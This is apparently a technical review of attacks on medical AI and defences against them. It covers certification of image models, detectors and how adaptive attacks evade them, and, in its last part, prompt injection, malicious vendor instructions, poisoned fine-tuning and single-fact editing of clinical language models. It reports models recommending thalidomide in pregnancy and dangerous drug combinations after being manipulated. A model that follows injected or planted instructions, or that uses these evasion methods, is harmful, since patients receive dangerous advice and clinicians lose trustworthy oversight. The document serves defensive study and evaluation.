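Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one grey level out of 255 has an L2 norm of √150,528 / 255, or 1.52, nearly five times the certified radius of 0.32. The certificate therefore covers a change of about a fifth of a grey level if the change is spread evenly over the image, or about 4.7 levels if it is confined to a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. To certify one level everywhere with the same vote of 90%, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be 1.19, which is larger than the whole brightness range.

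Such a guarantee doesn't protect against most of the threats in a hospital. Changing a patch of 20 × 20 grey pixels by 50 levels, as someone might to paint in a tumour, has a norm of 3.9, which is too large for the certificate to cover. The change is also too large if a scanner makes every image one level brighter. Even for changes it covers, the certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, not that it is right.

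Laousy and colleagues produced the first certificates for medical segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel to outline an organ or lesion. Each pixel needs its own guarantee, so a 0.1% risk of error per pixel could leave a 512 × 512 image with about 262 false guarantees. Fischer and colleagues had already addressed this problem by letting the software abstain on uncertain pixels and requiring stronger evidence for each of the others, which keeps the risk of any false guarantee in the whole image at 0.1%.

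Laousy and colleagues added a step before segmentation in which a diffusion model trained on everyday pictures removes most of the noise. The table gives their best network's results on a collection of 247 chest X-rays, a fifth of which they used for testing. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct outline, and 1 is perfect.

| Noise, σ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
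| None | None | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Segmentation of the lungs held up even under the heaviest noise, but segmentation of the collarbones, the smallest structures, did not. The scores are also slightly inflated because they exclude pixels on which the software abstained. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest radius covers a change of a third of a grey level in every pixel of a greyscale X-ray of this size. An early tumour can be much smaller than a collarbone, so certification would probably reduce accuracy most for the findings that radiologists most need help with.

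Without the cleaning step, developers have to train the segmentation model on noisy images. This training lowered the model's score on unaltered X-rays from 0.97 to 0.91 for lungs and from 0.93 to 0.84 for collarbones.

Other methods certify predictions without adding noise. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If the winning answer leads by a margin m, no change smaller than m/K can overturn it, and checking this takes a single run of the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks with up to two billion parameters and tested them on everyday photographs. With a radius of 0.14, their largest network classified 57.0% of photographs correctly and could certify 41.2%. Training for a radius of 1 lowered these figures to 41.0% and 22.4%. Even that radius doesn't cover a change of one grey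 level across the image, and few hospitals would accept such a loss of accuracy for it.

An attack can also distort a model's confidence without changing its diagnosis, which matters if a hospital sends only uncertain cases to a specialist. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) propose an upper limit on how poorly calibrated an attack can make the model. They group cases by confidence and add three terms for each group: the calibration error measured on clean images, an allowance for the number of cases, and the steepest slope of the confidence in that group multiplied by the radius. For a group of 200 cases with a measured error of 0.05 and a steepest slope of 2, their radius of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20, or 0.35.

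In tests on 11 collections of medical images, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups in the eight collections whose test images resembled the data used to set it. It held less often in the other three, and for a ResNet it held in as few as 23% of groups.

A strict certificate wouldn't fail this often. The method measures each slope only at the original image, although the slope may be steeper nearby. It also treats the accuracy lost under attack as chance variation in a sample, but an attacker chooses changes deliberately. The limits are also loose, typically differing from the true error by 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory, and a hospital shouldn't yet treat such a limit as a guarantee.

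### Who bears the loss of accuracy

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for a small group of patients. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and hardening a model lowers its overall accuracy by half a percentage point, or 50 more errors. If these errors were spread evenly, they would affect perhaps one patient with the rare disease. If they all fell on that group, half of its patients would lose a correct diagnosis, but overall accuracy would be the same.

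The loss of accuracy may well differ between classes. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reviews research outside medicine in which adversarial training widened the gaps in accuracy between classes. Explanations include differences in how hard the classes are to recognise and biases from pre-training.

For example, a measurement might typically be 0.50 in a common disease and 0.53 in a rare one. An ordinary model might draw its dividing line halfway, at 0.515. An attacker who can change the measurement by up to 0.02 can push a typical common case up to 0.52 or a typical rare case down to 0.51, so no line protects both. If there are 95 common cases for every 5 rare ones, adversarial training will tend to move the line to 0.52 to protect the common cases. Patients with the rare disease whose values lie between 0.515 and 0.52 will then be misdiagnosed even without an attack.

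The medical results above aren't detailed enough to tell whether this happens in practice. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' main measure pools the three kidney cancer subtypes, so the rarest subtype affects it least.

Pramana and colleagues break down their results by type of image, but not by patient. Adversarial training lowered the answer-only model's accuracy by 2.7 points on average. Accuracy rose slightly on X-rays and retinal photographs, but fell by 4.8 points on cross-sectional scans of the retina and, judging by the overall average, by about 7 on CT. A hospital that bought the model for CT would therefore lose more than twice as much accuracy as the reported average.

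Developers sometimes try to correct the imbalance by giving a neglected group more weight in training, but the same review cites evidence that this can leave the group's cases closer to the model's dividing line, where a smaller attack can change the answer. Developers who harden a model therefore need to compare it with the original within each group, with and without an attack. If the model detects 90% of cases in a group, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 patients from the group who have the disease. For some rare diseases, a single hospital takes years to see that many.

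## Detecting and filtering manipulated inputs

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it but can add software around it. The software might clean each image before it reaches the model, look for signs of tampering, or withhold the model's answer on unfamiliar cases. These defences often work well against attackers who don't know about them, but most have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

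### Cleaning the image first

Attack patterns often consist of fine detail, so the simplest defence is a low-pass filter, which removes that detail and keeps broad shapes. When Wang and colleagues filtered tissue images that carried their universal pattern, the pathology models recovered most of their lost accuracy.

The filter also removes detail that matters for diagnosis, which the researchers compare to using a microscope with a much weaker lens. Their figures imply that the mildest filter erases patterns that repeat less than about 4.5 micrometres apart, and the strongest erases those less than about 22 apart. A cell nucleus is typically 5 to 10 micrometres wide, so even the mildest filter blurs most of the texture inside it, which pathologists use to judge tumours. The researchers call this loss clinically unacceptable. That seems too strong if only the model receives the blurred copy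 and the pathologist keeps the original. But the test was to tell nine types of tissue apart, which needs little fine detail, and filtering might do more harm to a model that grades tumours.

The team then optimised a new pattern, filtering the attacked image at each step before passing it to the model, so the gradient favoured changes that would survive the blur. The new pattern was still faint, but the filter no longer gave much protection. Accuracy fell sharply on UNI2-h, the model used to make the pattern, and substantially on the six other models.

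A denoiser is a more selective filter, a network trained to remove the attack and leave the rest of the image unchanged. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) trained one for a model that classifies chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Training the denoiser to match the original pixels didn't help, because the attack had barely changed them. Training it to restore the scores the classifier gave the unattacked image raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 82%.

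They then put the same denoiser in front of a second model, COVID-Net. Attacked images had reduced that model's accuracy from 87% to 64%, and the denoiser reduced it further, to 33%. The scores for each diagnosis are consistent with COVID-Net classifying every X-ray as normal. The denoiser had learned to produce images that worked for the first model, whether or not they worked for others. None of the attacks took the denoiser into account, and the paper reports no test of it on unaltered X-rays, although nearly all X-rays in a hospital would be unaltered.

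An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, which may remove the attack. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, used one on children's chest X-rays. The autoencoder raised accuracy under attack by at most 16 percentage points, and never above 50%. Even these figures are doubtful, because one table gives an accuracy of 84% on clean images while another implies 38% for the same model, and an attack budget of 0.4 did hardly more damage than one of 0.001.

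Wang and colleagues also tried robustness tokens, which are extra trained values that a transformer processes along with the image. The tokens raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack from only 12.3% to 14.4%. They lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 9.96%, even though the attack had not been adapted to the tokens. A hospital therefore needs to test a filter with the exact model it will protect, on both clean and attacked images.

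### Voting over noisy copies

Some defences classify noisy copies of an input and take a vote, as randomized smoothing does, but without its robustness guarantee. Ashraf and colleagues describe a medical version, MedRDF, which also reports a confidence score and needs no retraining.

If a model correctly classifies 70% of the noisy copies of an input, a majority vote over 101 copies will almost always be right. But if an attack lowers that share to 40%, the vote will be right only about 2% of the time. An attacker can design an input to defeat the vote by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies, a standard technique called expectation over transformation.

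Randomness can also create a new weakness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence whose randomness made it misclassify the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the image until the defence misclassified it. At a 5% error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed. An insurer that uses a randomised model should therefore store its first answer to each image and reuse it when a clinic resubmits the claim.

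### Looking for odd values inside the model

A detector classifies an image as trustworthy or suspect without altering it. Many detectors examine the intermediate features that a diagnostic model computes. Kernel density detection, for example, compares a new image's features with those of training images in the predicted class. Each training image gets a value of almost 1 if its features are close to the new image's and almost 0 if they are distant, so a low average means that the new image is unusual.

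*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* reports that simple detectors of this kind reached an AUROC above 0.98 on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The paper attributes this to the attacks disturbing large regions outside the diseased area. However, it used only standard attacks, which were not designed to keep the features normal.

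Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, explain why standard attacks are so conspicuous. Suppose a model has two diagnoses, and a feature in its last hidden layer has a weight of 0.2 for "healthy" and 0.7 for "pneumonia". If an attacker wants "pneumonia" and the model currently gives it a probability p, the slope of the attacker's loss for that feature is

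(1 − p) × (0.2 − 0.7) = −0.5(1 − p)

This is negative for every value of p, so each step of the attack raises the feature. The attack also raises every other feature that favours pneumonia, and after many steps their values are far higher than in any real pneumonia case. Features are easier to change in medical models than in models of everyday photographs, so they end up further from their normal values.

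Yao and colleagues modeled the normal features in each layer of the network as a mixture of Gaussians, then added a term to the attack that pushes an altered image's features toward values common in real images. The altered images still changed the diagnosis and evaded a range of leading detectors on three medical datasets, including one of 3D scans. The high detection rates therefore seem to come more from attacks that weren't designed to evade detectors than from anything fundamental about medical images.

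### Checking the model's explanations

Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, looked for signs of attack in SHAP values, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer. On unaltered X-rays, the pixels that contributed most tended to cluster in the chest, but after an attack they were scattered across the image.

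The researchers report 77% accuracy at detecting attacks on intensive care records and 88% on chest X-rays, but the two figures come from different detectors. The first was trained on both genuine and attacked records. The second is an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the SHAP values of genuine cases, so a poor reconstruction suggests an attack. The table shows the percentage of cases each detector classified correctly and includes kernel density for comparison.

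| Detector | Intensive care records | X-rays, familiar attack | X-rays, unfamiliar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacked cases | 77 | 99–100 | 46–58 |
| Autoencoder | 66 | 85–88 | 86–88 |
| Kernel density | 67 | 83–84 | 66–72 |

The detector trained on attacked cases was almost perfect on X-rays, but it did little better than guessing when the attack changed. The autoencoder worked against both attacks but was weak on records, and it scored only 53% on a second set of them. Patients with an enlarged heart made up 29% of the X-ray dataset but 40% of the cases the autoencoder got wrong.

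Watson and Al Moubayed left adaptive attacks to future work, but they suggest one that would change the diagnosis while disturbing the SHAP values as little as possible.

### Declining to answer

A model can also withhold its answer when a case is unlike its training cases. Conformal methods test for this statistically. Developers set aside some cases with known diagnoses and give each a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest training cases with the same diagnosis. They compute the score for a new case and count how many of the set-aside cases are at least as strange.

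Suppose the developers have 199 known pneumonia X-rays and the model calls a new X-ray pneumonia. If only three of the 199 are at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is (3 + 1) / (199 + 1), or 2%. Because this is below a threshold of 5%, the software withholds the diagnosis and sends the case to a radiologist. If new pneumonia cases resemble the known ones, the software will reject no more than about 5% of them this way.

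Malware researchers adopted this idea because new malicious programs keep appearing and old detectors become unreliable without warning. Transcend, a system from 2017, compares each new program with known examples of the class the detector assigned it, and sets aside those that fit poorly. Analysts can then label the rejected programs and retrain the detector. They can also tell from a rising rejection rate, before they know the correct labels, that programs are changing.

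Hospitals could use the rejection rate in the same way to notice a new scanner or a different mix of patients. If a rare disease has fewer than 19 known cases, the p-value can't be as low as 5%, so the software would never reject that diagnosis. The software will reject diagnoses more often for patients who are unusual for their diagnosis, even if the average rejection rate stays at 5%. These extra rejections do little harm when a radiologist reads every image, but they could delay care in a screening programme that relies on the model.

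The 5% limit applies to genuine cases and can't be used to estimate how many attacks the software will catch. An attacker who knows the strangeness score can account for it in the attack, much as Yao and colleagues did with features. Declining to answer therefore works better against accidental change than against deliberate manipulation.

### A detector that supposedly can't be beaten

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds faint random noise to an image and measures how much the model's output changes. The noise hardly affects the output for a clean image, but it tends to disrupt an attack, moving the output back towards the original diagnosis. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median, and flags the image if the shift is more than twice the standard deviation seen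 in clean images.

The detector found an average of 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones across three types of medical image, three models and four standard attacks. These figures exclude images that the model had misclassified before the attack, as well as attacks that failed. When the researchers included all 624 test X-rays for one model, detection fell to 86.1%.

The paper's conclusion refers to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", on the grounds that an attack resistant to noise is difficult to create, but the paper reports no attempt to create one. Its attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which left the images just past the model's dividing line between diagnoses, where a little noise can easily push them back.

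For example, clean outputs might typically shift by 0.05, which would put the alarm threshold at 0.10. If an attack lowers the probability of disease from 0.95 to 0.48 and adding noise raises it to 0.80, the shift of 0.32 sets off the alarm. If the attacker instead lowers the probability to 0.05 and keeps it at about 0.09 with noise, the shift is only 0.04 and there is no alarm.

In 2019, Roth and colleagues proposed a very similar detector that caught 99% of attacks on small everyday photographs with 1% false alarms. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) beat it in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. They recorded the model's average output scores for genuine images of each class, with and without noise, then used PGD to make attacked images match both sets of scores. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these images, even when 5% false alarms were allowed, so it flagged attacked images less often than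 genuine ones.

Retraining the detector on these new attacks raised its detection rate to 62.7%, but another adaptive attack reduced it to 1.7%. Repeating the cycle many times during training produced a detector that caught 2.9%. Tramèr and colleagues independently used a similar method to reduce the original detector's detection rate to zero.

The 2026 detector may be easier to beat because its models distinguish only two diagnoses and have a single output. An attacker has to match two numbers, the output with noise and the output without it, whereas the earlier attacks had to match ten scores in each case.

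To support the claim, the researchers would need to attack the model and the detector together. They should use the detector's own type of noise, average the gradient over many random draws, and push the image's outputs toward those of typical genuine images with the incorrect target diagnosis. They should continue the attack after the diagnosis changes, using many steps, several restarts and a range of limits on how much the image can change. An attack should count as successful only if it changes the diagnosis without raising an alarm, and the results should include every image at a fixed false-alarm rate. Removing the limit on changes is a useful sanity check, because the attacker could then substitute another person's genuine X-ray, so a working attack should nearly always succeed.

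A detector may still be vulnerable after its designers have seriously tried to break it. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 published defences, nearly all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks, and weakened every one. Their attacks were usually simpler than the original papers' attacks, but each had to be adjusted to the particular defence. An outside team should therefore try to break the detector before a hospital relies on it. Combining the detector with adversarial training may still help, because adversarial training makes it harder to imitate the scores of another class.

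### One attack in 10,000 images

Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise their universal pattern. The smaller of two versions detected 99.66% of attacked images and correctly cleared 98.69% of clean ones. They report an adaptive attack on the low-pass filter but none on this detector, so the figures apply only to attackers who don't try to evade detection.

Most of the detector's alarms would be false if attacks were rare, even without an adaptive attack. If one image in 10,000 were manipulated, the detector would almost certainly find it, but would also flag 1.31% of the 9,999 clean images, or about 131. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The table compares this with a manipulation rate of one in 100, which is conceivable for images sent to an insurer.

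| Detector | Attacks found (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | False alarms per attack found, 1 in 10,000 | False alarms per attack found, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, smaller | 99.66 | 1.31 | 131 | 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger | 99.78 | 0.48 | 48 | 0.5 |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | 94.8 | 3.0 | 316 | 3.1 |

The same detector could therefore be useful to an insurer but a nuisance in a hospital. If an adaptive attack cut the share of attacks the smaller detector catches to 2%, the detector would raise about 6,500 false alarms for each attack it found at the lower rate.

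These figures are for small images. If software cuts a whole slide into 1,000 pieces of that size, the detector will flag about 13 of them when the slide is clean and about 997 when somebody has added the pattern to the whole slide. A laboratory could investigate only slides with, say, more than half their pieces flagged, which should remove most false alarms. It would first need to check that false alarms don't cluster on particular slides, as they might with an unusual stain or a rare tumour.

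### What staff should do after an alarm

Staff should first set aside the model's answer, so that it doesn't influence anyone, and ask a pathologist to read the original glass slide. The patient's diagnosis then doesn't have to wait for the investigation.

Wang and colleagues recommend rescanning the slide locally when its image triggers the alarm. If the new scan passes, someone may have altered the stored file or intercepted it in transit, and the hospital's security team should investigate. If the new scan also triggers the alarm, staff should scan a reference slide known to be clean. An alarm on the reference slide suggests a problem with the scanner. If the reference slide passes, the researchers suspect the patient's slide, since someone could in theory etch an attack pattern into the glass or coverslip.

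At realistic attack rates, that last conclusion will usually be wrong. If unusual tissue caused a false alarm, it will probably cause another when staff rescan the slide, and the reference slide will pass. Before suspecting tampering, the laboratory should cut a fresh section from the same tissue, mount it on glass from a different batch and scan that. If the alarm persists, the tissue is probably the cause.

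Staff should check a flagged X-ray or CT scan by comparing the archived image with the copy on the scanner's workstation, or with a digital fingerprint taken when the scanner created the image, because repeating the scan would expose the patient to more radiation. A mismatch is much stronger evidence of tampering than the detector's alarm. The comparison could also catch a digitally added tumour, which a detector trained on faint noise patterns would probably miss.

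## Protecting clinical language models

An attacker can manipulate a language model with ordinary sentences, without using gradients. In prompt injection, the attacker puts text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Many defences look for instructions and often miss text that reads like a colleague's opinion.

### Why text differs from pixels

Text has no useful equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used to define attacks on images. Deleting "not" from "do not give penicillin" could kill an allergic patient, whereas rewriting an entire letter may leave its meaning intact. A guarantee that no single-word change could alter a model's advice would be dangerous, because some of those changes should alter it.

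A language model also receives instructions and data together, in one sequence of tokens that contains the hospital's instructions, the doctor's question and any documents. Database software used to have a similar weakness, which let text typed into a form run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no separate input for data. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, though this is only a learned tendency and may fail on an unusual document.

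*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes prompt injection as a problem of authority, because an outside source with no right to direct the system influences it through text. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text, while in an indirect one, someone else puts it in material the system later reads while helping an honest user.

### Where untrusted text gets in

Suppose an assistant prepares a doctor for an appointment. It reads the patient's messages, which anyone with the patient's password could have written, and a referral letter, which may contain invisible text, like the imported record used to take over the AI scribe in HiddenLayer's test. If it looks up a guideline or a paper, it reads pages that strangers may have published. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test of this last risk, in which models had to choose between an authentic guideline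 excerpt and an altered one for 500 invented hospital cases.

A model that can read text in images can also receive instructions through them. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024) studies such attacks in cancer care.

Each tool the assistant uses gives attackers another route. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only has to place text somewhere the assistant will look, such as an email or a database entry. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) notes that ordinary database tampering can become prompt injection when software builds prompts from the database's contents.

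### Thalidomide for morning sickness

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) is the Korean study that newspapers reported in early 2026. Its researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment and then asks whether it is safe. They ran each scenario on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. The 94.4% success rate covers only the 108 conversations with an attack, 102 of which produced an unsafe recommendation. Four of the 108 conversations without an attack also produced one.

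Software added the attack to the patient's third message. In the milder scenarios, the attack used details of the patient's case to promote red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. In the five most dangerous scenarios, it used invented research or guidelines to promote treatments such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, although thalidomide causes severe birth defects. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times and was the only model to resist any of the attacks. Two turns later, the manipulated advice persisted in 69.4% of the attacked conversations.

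The paper gives success rates of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios and 93.3% for the next group, but the two figures seem to be swapped. Its list of scenarios and its account of the failures imply 42 successes in 45 attempts, or 93.3%, for the most dangerous scenarios.

In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs per model are too few to rank them, since five successes in five runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 55%. Newer models have since replaced all six, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the replacements.

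The attack on the leading models simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that changed the message before it reached the model. Such code could usually change the reply too, and show the patient advice the model never gave. Making the model more resistant would not prevent this. An attacker who can only plant a document can't alter the reply directly, so the model's resistance matters more in that case, but the study didn't test planted documents.

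### When the vendor's instructions are malicious

A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model adds its own instructions, which doctors usually can't see. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if these instructions are malicious. They also tested poisoned fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further on harmful answers and then distributes it. The table gives results for the notes of about 200 intensive care patients.

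| Model | Condition | Recommended COVID-19 vaccine (%) | Recommended a dangerous drug combination (%) | Recommended an MRI scan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Normal | 88.1 | 1.0 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | Malicious instructions | 6.5 | 61.2 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | Poisoned training | 20.4 | 60.2 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Normal | 99.5 | 3.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Malicious instructions | 2.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 |
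| Llama-3.3 70B | Poisoned training | 12.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 |

The malicious instructions specified what the models should recommend and appeared where a vendor's legitimate instructions would go. A model that ignored instructions there would be useless to honest vendors, so the results mostly measure how closely the models follow instructions from whoever controls the product. Yang and colleagues recommend making all such instructions visible to users, and a hospital could require this in its contract.

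The poisoned training used 1,000 notes and had no hidden trigger. Its effect grew with the share of harmful answers, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about three-quarters of the answers were harmful. That share is much larger than a backdoor with a rare trigger needs, probably because clean answers to similar questions dilute the harmful ones.

Yang and colleagues report that poisoning GPT-4o barely affected its scores on three medical benchmarks. This is true of seven of their nine comparisons, but in the other two the score fell by 3.7 and 6.5 percentage points, each more than three times the standard error of the difference. A hospital would probably not notice even these drops, because it would have no clean copy of the model for comparison.

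None of the methods tested for detecting or undoing the attacks was reliable. GPT-4's accuracy at telling harmful responses from clean ones was below 1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the figure presumably counts only the harmful responses, nearly all of which GPT-4 accepted. Poisoned models tended to have larger parameter changes, and shrinking those changes cut the attack's success rate on X-rays from 100% to 72% but helped less on other tasks.

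Paraphrasing inputs to the poisoned GPT-4o reduced the attack's success by an average of 43 percentage points. When the attackers had included paraphrased prompts in the poisoned training data, the reduction was only 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3 70B.

### Editing a single fact

An attacker can also change what a model "knows" without any training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* treats part of one layer as a lookup table. A phrase about insulin, for example, reaches the layer as a list of numbers k. The layer multiplies k by a matrix W to produce another list, v, which leads the model to say that insulin treats high blood sugar. The attacker works out a list v* that would lead it to say low blood sugar instead, then changes the matrix. In simplified form, the new matrix is

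W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*. For a different phrase, represented by the vector q, the output changes by (v* − v) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk), which is close to zero if q is nearly orthogonal to k. The edit therefore changes one fact and has little effect on most others.

The researchers tested this on 1,025 false biomedical statements. The edited models also gave the false answers to reworded questions, and sometimes produced further conclusions based on them. In a separate test, they edited the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 with false statements related to medical exam questions, and 36% of its answers changed.

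This attack requires access to the model's parameters, so a hospital is most exposed if it downloads a model that strangers have modified. Staff could test the model with questions about the doses and contraindications of the drugs the hospital uses most, but they would miss edits that affect only other drugs.

### False details that nobody planted

Many false statements in medical records are honest mistakes, such as a misspelt drug name or an old diagnosis that staff keep copying forward. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), researchers tested how language models handle false details by giving them descriptions of fictional patients, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025)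 reports that models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases. A cautionary prompt reduced the rate, but not to zero.

The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classifies both this study and the one by Clusmann and colleagues as unlike real clinical use, because both misrepresent facts on purpose. That objection is fair if someone quotes 83% as an everyday error rate, but it is weaker against a security test, since attackers also misrepresent facts on purpose. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a more realistic design, which inserts one false recommendation into real discharge notes.

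Even true and openly labelled text can influence a model. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 33 clinical scenarios, sometimes preceded by a real drug advertisement. According to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), the models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it. When the models gave written reasons, the advertisement appeared in those reasons only about 30% of the time.

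ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that recommendations from Google's models shifted most on average, while those from Anthropic's changed little. Ads for inferior treatments generally did not sway the models, so the ads mostly influenced choices between acceptable drugs. A check for unsafe advice would not detect this influence, but a drug company could profit from it.

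Teaching a model to distrust everything it reads would also make it less able to use good advice. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) compared eight families of leading models on their own, after an expert's comments, and after misleading comments. As the title indicates, the same openness to clinicians' input can lead a model to accurate or harmful decisions.

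### Separating trusted from untrusted text

The simplest defences copy the database solution as far as a prompt allows. Developers mark where the patient's record begins and ends, tell the model not to obey anything in the record, or repeat the task after it. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested these and four other existing defences on 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. They used eight attacks, two using instructions and six using persuasion. Each attack added one passage to the record in favour of a wrong answer.

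The study focused mainly on systems where several copies of a model, called agents, discuss a case as a team of doctors would. Discussion did not consistently protect against attacks. With Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against the model alone and 26.8% against a team system called MDAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded more often against the team (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). All the agents read the same planted passage, so they tended to make the same mistake, as image networks in an ensemble often do.

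The table gives results for MDAgents. Attack success is the percentage of correctly answered questions on which the attack changed the answer to the one the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen (%) | Attack success, Llama (%) | Accuracy with no attack, Qwen (%) | Accuracy with no attack, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 81.4 |
| Markers around the record | 27.8 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 80.2 |
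| Warning in the prompt | 18.7 | 61.1 | 90.5 | 78.8 |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7 | 55.5 | 90.5 | 78.2 |
| Model trained to ignore injections (Meta-SecAlign) | Not tested | 54.7 | Not tested | 61.9 |
| Software that removes suspected injections (PromptArmor) | 15.0 | 23.9 | 90.7 | 80.4 |
| Checking judgements against findings | 3.7 | 7.4 | 89.0 | 81.2 |

Markers didn't help, and the specially trained model lost almost 20 points of accuracy for a small gain in protection. Using the best existing defence for each attack stopped both attacks that gave instructions. The third attack, a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists, contained no instructions for a defence to detect, and it still succeeded 31% of the time with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

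Sakib and colleagues then asked the models that had followed a planted passage to compare it with the patient's symptoms and test results, and the models rejected 84% to 89% of the passages. The last defence in the table builds on this. After the system gives an answer, a model sorts the record's sentences into findings, such as a blood pressure, and judgements, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation. If any judgement supports the answer, a separate step checks every judgement against the findings. The software deletes any that fail, and the system answers again.

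The paper reports that the method still works against attackers who know about it or who rewrite their text after seeing the answer. But the method treats the findings as evidence, so an attacker who invents a laboratory result instead of an opinion could make the false judgement look supported. The studies of fabricated details suggest that models are poor at detecting them, and no model could reliably detect a plausible but false potassium level from the text alone. The hospital would have to check the value against the laboratory's own system.

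The gains were also smaller when models wrote free-text advice, which is closer to ordinary use. Sakib and colleagues tested this with cases from *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark with unsafe recommendations planted in retrieved documents, where answers are graded for harm from 0 to 4. The share of answers graded 2 or higher fell from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents with Qwen. Some of the remaining harmful answers may be the model's own mistakes, since this measure includes cases the model would have got wrong without the planted recommendations.

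Lee, Jang and Choi found that defences which reduce moderate harm don't always reduce severe harm, so a hospital should assess both. Their harm rates should be interpreted cautiously, because about 27% of the judge model's verdicts on attacked cases were unreadable and they counted these as unsafe.

Reminding a model about safety also helps only partly. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes a test that gave 20 open models unsafe clinical instructions. Short reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%.

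### Limiting what the assistant can do

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises referral letters needs to read one patient's file, but not to order drugs, open other patients' files or send anything outside the hospital. Tighter limits might have kept HiddenLayer's team away from the scribe's passwords and transcripts, even if the hidden text had taken over the model.

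The podcast Code & Cure recommends limiting medical AI to the access it needs (least privilege), but nobody seems to have measured the benefit in a clinical assistant. It should work well against data theft because ordinary software enforces the limit, which text given to the model can't change. It does little to prevent bad advice, since giving advice is the assistant's job. Restricting output to a fixed format has the same weakness, because a model that can only return a diagnosis code can't leak a transcript but can still return the wrong code.

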